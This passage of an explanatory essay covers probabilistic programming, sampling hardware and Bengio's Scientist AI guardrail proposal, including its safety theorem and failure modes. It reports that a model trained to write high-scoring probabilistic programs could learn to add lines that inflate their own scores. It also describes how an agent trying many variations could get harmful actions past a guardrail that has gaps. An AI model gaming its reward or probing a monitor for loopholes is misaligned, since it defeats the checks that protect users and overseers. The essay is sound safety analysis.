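| Gold in a rod, 30 tests | 16,384 | 192 | Sensible, less clearly better |
| Gold in a rod, 150 tests | 16,384 | 71 | Clearly better |

On the polling problem and the larger gold problem, a single program again received essentially all the weight. When this happens, the method amounts to a search for the best model, and its answer depends on whether the language model wrote a good one. Domke shows that the number of programs needed grows with the mismatch between the programs the language model tends to write and those the data support.

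Weighting programs by likelihood also makes cheating possible. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) points out that many probabilistic languages let a program add an arbitrary number to its own log score. A line that adds 100 multiplies the program's weight by $e^{100}$ without improving its fit to the data. A language model trained to write high-scoring programs could learn to include such lines, so the language has to rule them out.

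Probabilistic inference can also control what a language model writes. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) treat a constraint on the text as an observation and use a particle filter to sample answers that satisfy it. If the model is writing a database query, for example, the filter gives a draft that breaks the grammar a weight of zero and replaces it with a copy of a better draft. This takes about as much computation as beam search, a standard way of looking for probable text.

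Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed this into a system called GenLM. They tested it on data-science code, database queries, goal inference and molecule design, and small open models using it outperformed models more than eight times larger. Unlike the power distribution, this target conditions on real requirements, so the sampling has a clear purpose. Nearly all the knowledge still comes from the language model, and the tests measured the quality of the answers, not whether the system sampled them in the right proportions.

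In the MIT thesis *Scaling Bayesian inference for generative models via probabilistic programming*, Loula Guimarães de Campos (2025) combines GenLM with Bayesian models of tables that scale to hundreds of millions of rows on graphics processors. These models handle far more rows than TabPFN-3.5 accepts and are meant to answer a wider range of questions. But the number of rows measures the amount of data, not the difficulty of the posterior. Once the parameters of a typical table model are fixed, its rows are independent, so a processor can handle them in parallel. The result therefore shows that Bayesian methods can use large datasets, but it is little evidence about how they would handle a room full of people whose beliefs depend on each other. Loula Guimarães de Campos describes the work as first steps.

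### What sampling hardware can change

Ordinary chips use much of their energy on precise arithmetic that sampling hardly requires. Mansinghka proposed circuits that produce random bits with chosen probabilities, and estimated that they could run MCMC on hundreds of thousands of variables in real time. His group founded a company, Navia Systems, to build such machines. ProbComp says they could be 100 to 10,000 times more power-efficient.

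In *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026) describe Z1, a planned chip from the company Extropic with about 250,000 random bits. It would Gibbs-sample all of them one to ten million times a second, using an estimated $3 \times 10^{-10}$ joules each time, or about three milliwatts at full speed. For one small problem with Gaussian unknowns, they project that the chip would use 390,000 times less energy per update than an Nvidia H100 processor, but this estimate leaves out the energy needed to read out the results. The chip would also take 15 times as long, because the readout is slow, and the H100 was calculating the posterior exactly. All the demonstrations so far ran in simulation.

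Working hardware exists on a smaller scale. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (Chao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a reconfigurable chip programmed to find the factors of 4,891, which are 67 and 73. The chip was about 33,000 times faster than a standard formulation of the problem in software. Restating the problem with two continuous variables instead of 133 binary ones made it about 3,000 times faster on an ordinary processor, and the new chip made it 11 times faster again. Most of the gain therefore came from a better representation, as it did when ecologists marginalised the hidden states in their model of geese. A specialised method that constructs candidate answers analytically was faster than the same sampler on an ordinary processor, and dividing by each prime in turn finds the answer at the nineteenth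 attempt.

A faster chip divides the running time by a constant, so how much it helps depends on how the running time grows with the dimension $d$. The work for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a well-shaped target grows like $d^{5/4}$, so a chip 10,000 times faster could handle about 1,600 times as many dimensions in the same time. Crossing between two Gaussians whose separation grows with the dimension takes time proportional to $e^{d/2}$, so the same chip could handle only about 18 more dimensions.

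Amico and colleagues illustrate the limit with two bits coupled with strength $J$ so that they tend to agree. To get from "both on" to "both off", a Gibbs sampler must pass through an unlikely state in which the bits disagree, so the mixing time grows like $e^{2J}$. At $J = 15$ that is about $10^{13}$ steps, or 12 days at Z1's top speed, even though the distribution is almost the same as a fair coin toss between the two states. They deal with this by changing the algorithm so that a series of simpler models turns noise into data in stages, and training penalises any stage that mixes too slowly.

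Constant-factor speedups can still change which algorithms are worth using. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) argues that if hardware can make random steps using almost no resources, diffusion models could use more informative steps than the simple noise they use now. Graphics processors also sped up neural networks by only a constant factor, but it was large enough to change the field.

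### A limit of principle or a lack of investment

The results so far partly reflect where money and effort went. Companies built chips, software and datasets for training neural networks, and ProbComp complains that these tools do not support the mixture of methods it needs. Neural networks also disappointed for years. In the debate about Solomonoff induction, the sceptic cited their failure to produce strong AI in the 1970s as evidence that they fell far short of ideal learning. Dismissing neural networks on that basis would have been a mistake, and dismissing probabilistic programs because of their record so far could be one too.

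But some of the difference in investment was a reasonable response to a technical difference. Neural networks attracted money because a larger network trained on more data usually worked better, without being redesigned. Bayesian Program Learning showed no such pattern. Extending it from letters to faces or conversations would have required a new model and a new way to search it. Extra computation would not have replaced that work, and it achieves almost nothing when a Markov chain needs exponentially many steps to cross a bottleneck.

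Training also has to find only one setting of the weights that predicts well, while a posterior sampler has to find all the important explanations and weigh them correctly. Both tasks are hard in the worst case, but sampling is more demanding, so it is unsurprising that training scaled sooner. This does not show that sampling can't scale. The record is strong evidence against one version of the programme, in which people write the models and a single general-purpose engine performs the inference. It is much weaker evidence against systems that learn their models and fit an inference algorithm to each one, because hardly anyone has tried those at a comparable scale.

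Language models can now write probabilistic models, and perhaps specialised samplers, with little human effort. This may help show whether probabilistic programs were held back by a shortage of expert labour or by the difficulty of inference. If labour was the obstacle, progress should speed up. If machine-written models multiply but their posteriors remain too hard to sample, the obstacle was inference.

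## The Bayesian posterior as a target for safe AI: the Scientist AI proposal

Supporters of probabilistic programs mainly hoped to build more capable machines, but some safety researchers want a posterior because a system that weighs every theory consistent with its data should be more cautious than one that has settled on a single theory. Yoshua Bengio's research programme, now based at LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director, is built on this idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. One early use would be as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose and blocks the dangerous ones.

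### One theory or many

Suppose an AI agent that runs a waterworks proposes adding a new chemical to the water. Two theories of how the chemical behaves fit all existing records equally well. The chance that it poisons someone is 0.1% under theory A and 60% under theory B. The operators accept risks of up to 1%.

Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting the data. Both theories fit, so the network can settle on theory A alone, in which case it estimates a risk of 0.1% and approves the action. Averaging over both theories gives a risk of 30%, so the guardrail blocks the action. Averaging also helps with ambiguous instructions. If "harm" has several plausible meanings, the system can reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them.

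This protection depends on how much weight the theory that predicts danger gets. The proposed prior, like Solomonoff's, halves a theory's weight for each extra bit. If B takes seven more bits than A, about one character of plain text, its weight falls from 50% to 0.8%. The average risk then falls to 0.6%, so the guardrail approves the action. Bengio and colleagues recognise that the choice of language for writing theories is important. In this example, it could change whether the guardrail allows the chemical into the water.

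### From two networks to one Predictor

The 2025 design has two parts, both neural networks. A world model generates theories of cause and effect in proportion to their posterior probability, and an inference machine answers questions by approximating the average over those theories. The inference machine can learn partly from simulations that the world model produces. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. Its rules fit on a page and playing well takes a large network, but the rules are enough to generate as many practice games as training requires.

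The Scientist AI proposal concerns a posterior over explanations of the world, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a posterior over its weights. The proposal uses amortised methods such as GFlowNets to approximate the posterior over explanations, because Bengio and colleagues consider MCMC slow and inaccurate when a distribution has many modes. They acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on fairly short theories in narrow fields.

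Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the central network, now called the Predictor, in more detail. It treats the world as a vast collection of statements, each true or false. Given that statement $x$ is true, it estimates the probability of statement $y$:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior, $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ observations and $P_n$ is the exact posterior.

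Most text shows only that somebody said something. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, software would therefore rewrite it before training as a record that a particular source made this claim on a particular date. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a separate unknown, and the Predictor has to assign it a probability as it explains why people make the claim. Users can then ask what is true rather than what a person would say. The aim is to learn from human writing without imitating the goals and deceptions in it.

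Training also must not reward the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A system rewarded for its future accuracy could benefit from making the world easier to predict. Training on a fixed set of past observations removes that incentive.

### Direct answers, averaged answers and the guardrail

The Predictor can answer a question directly, in a single pass. Alternatively, a second network called the Explainer proposes statements that might help to explain the case, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. The system samples $S$ sets of these statements with their truth values, $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(S)}$, and averages:

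$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} Q(y \mid x, z^{(s)}).$$

Suppose an inspector reports that a pump has failed. The Predictor assigns a 70% probability to the inspector being careful. It gives the report a 90% chance of being true if the inspector is careful and a 40% chance if not. Together, these estimates imply that the report is true with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$. If the Predictor's direct estimate were 60%, the training objective would penalise the inconsistency. People can also read the explanations and check them.

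For the guardrail, designers describe a harmful event $H$ in ordinary language. The system compares the probability of $H$ if it releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer:

$$\Delta = \max\bigl\{0,\; \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold})\bigr\}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds the answer. With $\alpha = 1$, it would block an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.5%, since $\Delta$ is 1.6. But it would release one that raises the risk from 30% to 35%, where $\Delta$ is 0.23, even though the absolute increase in risk is more than ten times as large. The rule therefore suits rare harms better than common ones. It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, and Bengio and colleagues say that cases where withholding is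 risky need a separate analysis.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The table lists the main claims of the 2026 paper. $C$ and $R$ are the two quantities in its safety theorem.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior does not favour any future outcome over another that the prior treats identically | Proved |
| Training brings the Predictor close to the exact posterior on the questions it will face | Assumed |
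| If so, confident answers that the exact posterior does not support become rare | Proved |
| Statements about the world keep their intended meaning inside the network | Assumed |
| The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most $C \times R$ | Proved, if a finite $C$ exists |
| $C$ and $R$ are small | Argued informally |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk acceptable | Assumed |

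The last assumption is needed because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the system releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05. Every answer passes the check, but if the increases add up, the risk of harm rises from 0.1% to 13%.

The safety theorem addresses the worry that training might produce a network that systematically underestimates harm. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, deploying it would raise the risk of $H$ by more than the designers allow. The theorem groups networks with similar training loss. $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any group before training, when the weights are random, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 10, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in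 100,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only if $C$ and $R$ are small, and neither can be calculated directly. Bengio and colleagues point out that testing could show $R$ to be large but could not certify that it is small.

They argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a chatbot that could gradually damage its users' mental health. Harming 100 users over 100 crucial turns each would take 10,000 wrong judgements. If 1% of networks made each error, independently of the others, the fraction that made all of them would be $10^{-20000}$.

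They say that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence, the fraction could be far larger. A network that lacks the theory that gradual manipulation harms people would misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If 1% of the networks in one group lacked that theory, $R$ would be at least 1%, even if none of them had a hidden goal.

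The argument that $C$ is small has a similar gap. Training that ignores consequences does not select for harmful networks, which is a good reason not to expect deliberate deception. But some theories, including ones that predict harm, could still be hard for training to find.

### What has been built

In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said his team planned to build a working prototype. They intended to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and to fine-tune existing language models, to see whether the models become more honest without losing capability. Fine-tuning takes less computation, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to systems trained from scratch.

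LawZero's July announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the safety argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". Neither the paper nor the announcement reports results from a trained Predictor. The paper sets out requirements for the software that rewrites source texts but does not give an algorithm. LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment in which existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. This may help show whether models can recognise that they are being trained, but it does not test posterior averaging.

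### The replies to intractability

A posterior over every statement that people can express includes all the hard posteriors that theorists have constructed. Bengio and colleagues accept that exact inference is intractable, but reply that their accuracy claims, like many in learning theory, apply in the limit of unlimited data and computation. In their 2025 paper, they add that more computation should always bring the network closer to the right answer, because the training objective has a single best solution and the world model can generate unlimited practice data.

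A guarantee in the limit is weak reassurance, because Metropolis–Hastings has one too and can still take exponentially long. Gradient descent may fail to find the best solution even when there is only one, and if one-way functions exist, no feasible amount of training is enough for some posteriors. The 2026 paper leaves measuring the error caused by limited computation to future work.

Another reply is to leave a safety margin. If the Predictor's error is at most $\delta$, the guardrail can approve an action only when the estimated risk is at least $\delta$ below the limit. With a limit of 1% and an error of up to 0.4 percentage points, the waterworks would approve only actions with an estimated risk of 0.6% or less. This works when errors are small and the operators know how large they can be. But a network that has missed theory B estimates 0.1% when the right answer is 30%. A margin large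 enough to cover that error would be larger than the 1% limit itself, so the guardrail would block every action.

The convergence assumption also concerns typical questions. The paper proves from this assumption that, with enough training, the network will rarely give a probability below 1% when the exact posterior is above 2%. The network can still be badly wrong on rare questions, which may well include those about dangerous proposals. If it badly misjudges one question in a million and handles 100 million a day, it makes 100 such errors daily.

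Abstaining when uncertain is a stronger reply, because the system only has to recognise that a question is hard, without solving it. Suppose an agent asks to run a program whose behaviour depends on a cryptographic secret. The guardrail could refuse any program it cannot analyse. This makes the system less useful, and it works only if the guardrail can detect that the program is too hard to analyse.

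Bengio and colleagues also separate safety from accuracy. They argue that a poor approximation may give wrong answers but does not give the network an incentive to influence the world. This is persuasive about hidden goals, but the 2026 paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. The water would be just as poisonous if the guardrail had made such a mistake.

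Limited computation can also bias the weights of theories the system has found. Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that an approximate system will tend to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory's predictions are hard to compute. They see this as partly useful, since it is why scientists use chemistry rather than the equations of quantum physics for large molecules. But a theory that is hard to compute with can still be true. If the network underestimated theory B's likelihood by a factor of 150, the estimated risk at the waterworks would fall from 30% to 0.5%, and the guardrail would approve the chemical.

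### Missing the theory that predicts harm

A sampler that misses modes can miss theory B altogether. The 2025 paper acknowledges this problem and compares the search for theories to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. The person can use patterns in the terrain to decide where to look, but has no guarantee of finding them all.

The proposed remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have put forward. This should help a lot, because checking a theory is usually much easier than finding it, and people have already written down the dangers of many familiar actions. It helps least with new technologies and with plans that an AI agent came up with on its own.

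The system might not detect that it had missed a theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest using confidence intervals to allow for errors in the network's estimates. These intervals suit theories that the network has found but weighted slightly wrongly, but a theory it has never found can't be detected from its estimates, just as a missing mode can't be detected from importance weights.

Comparing direct and averaged answers is a partial check. Potash (2026) tried this in *Latent Coherence* on seven current language models that had no Scientist AI training. Each model read a short set of records and estimated the probability of an event directly. In separate calls, it estimated the probability of each possible explanation and of the event under each one, which together give the averaged answer. All figures in the table are averages in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.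 The last two columns give the error of the direct answer when the two answers differed by at most 0.1 and when they differed by more than 0.5.

| Model | Gap between the two answers | Error when they agreed | Error when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
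| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.68 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

A difference between a model's direct answer and its average over explanations was a useful warning of error, although the two answers differed only two and four times for the first two models. This is partly automatic, because two different answers cannot both be right. Averaging over explanations did not reliably improve accuracy. When the two answers differed, the average was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, but the direct answer had the smaller typical error for Haiku and DeepSeek.

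Potash's questions also listed the possible explanations, so they could not show whether a model would have generated them on its own. If the Predictor and the Explainer both omit theory B, both routes agree on a risk of 0.1%. The check can catch the omission only if one of the routes reflects theory B. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a stricter test that compares language models' beliefs with an exact posterior, but this is possible only for problems small enough to solve exactly.

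An agent that searches for loopholes makes gaps more dangerous. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that tries 10,000 harmful variations would get about ten approved on average. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest between agent and guardrail is hopeless. He proposes training the two together as one network so that the agent does not learn to exploit areas where the guardrail is uncertain. But a guardrail that has missed theory B may be wrong without being uncertain.

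### Whether the posterior helps in unfamiliar situations

In an online discussion of Bengio's agenda, a sceptic doubted that the Bayesian part adds much. The sceptic saw no explanation of how approximating the posterior would make a system behave better on inputs unlike its training data, and argued that an ensemble of capable, interpretable predictors would provide most of the benefit, with interpretability being the hard part. The other participant replied that the Bayesian part is central to Bengio's reasons for the agenda and that an explicitly Bayesian method could still have advantages.

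The 2025 paper suggests using the world model to simulate rare and dangerous situations, as developers of self-driving cars already do, and training the inference machine on them. The 2026 paper also requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so an unfamiliar situation would be a new combination of familiar parts. Both ideas depend on the world model having the right theories. If it lacks theory B, none of its simulations will show the chemical poisoning anyone.

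Existing experiments give some support to the sceptic. In Izmailov's comparison, the most faithful posterior sampler did worse than an ensemble on corrupted images. But the prior over network weights was a plausible cause, and a prior over short explanations may not have that problem.

Ensembles can also miss theory B. If training leads to theory A 95% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten separately trained networks will all learn A. Ordinary training does not penalise this, whereas an objective whose only optimum is the posterior does, at least in principle. Researchers could test how much this matters in practice by building problems in which two known theories fit the training data equally well but predict different results for new cases. They could then train an ensemble and a Predictor with the same amount of computation and compare how often each gives the second theory its proper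 weight.
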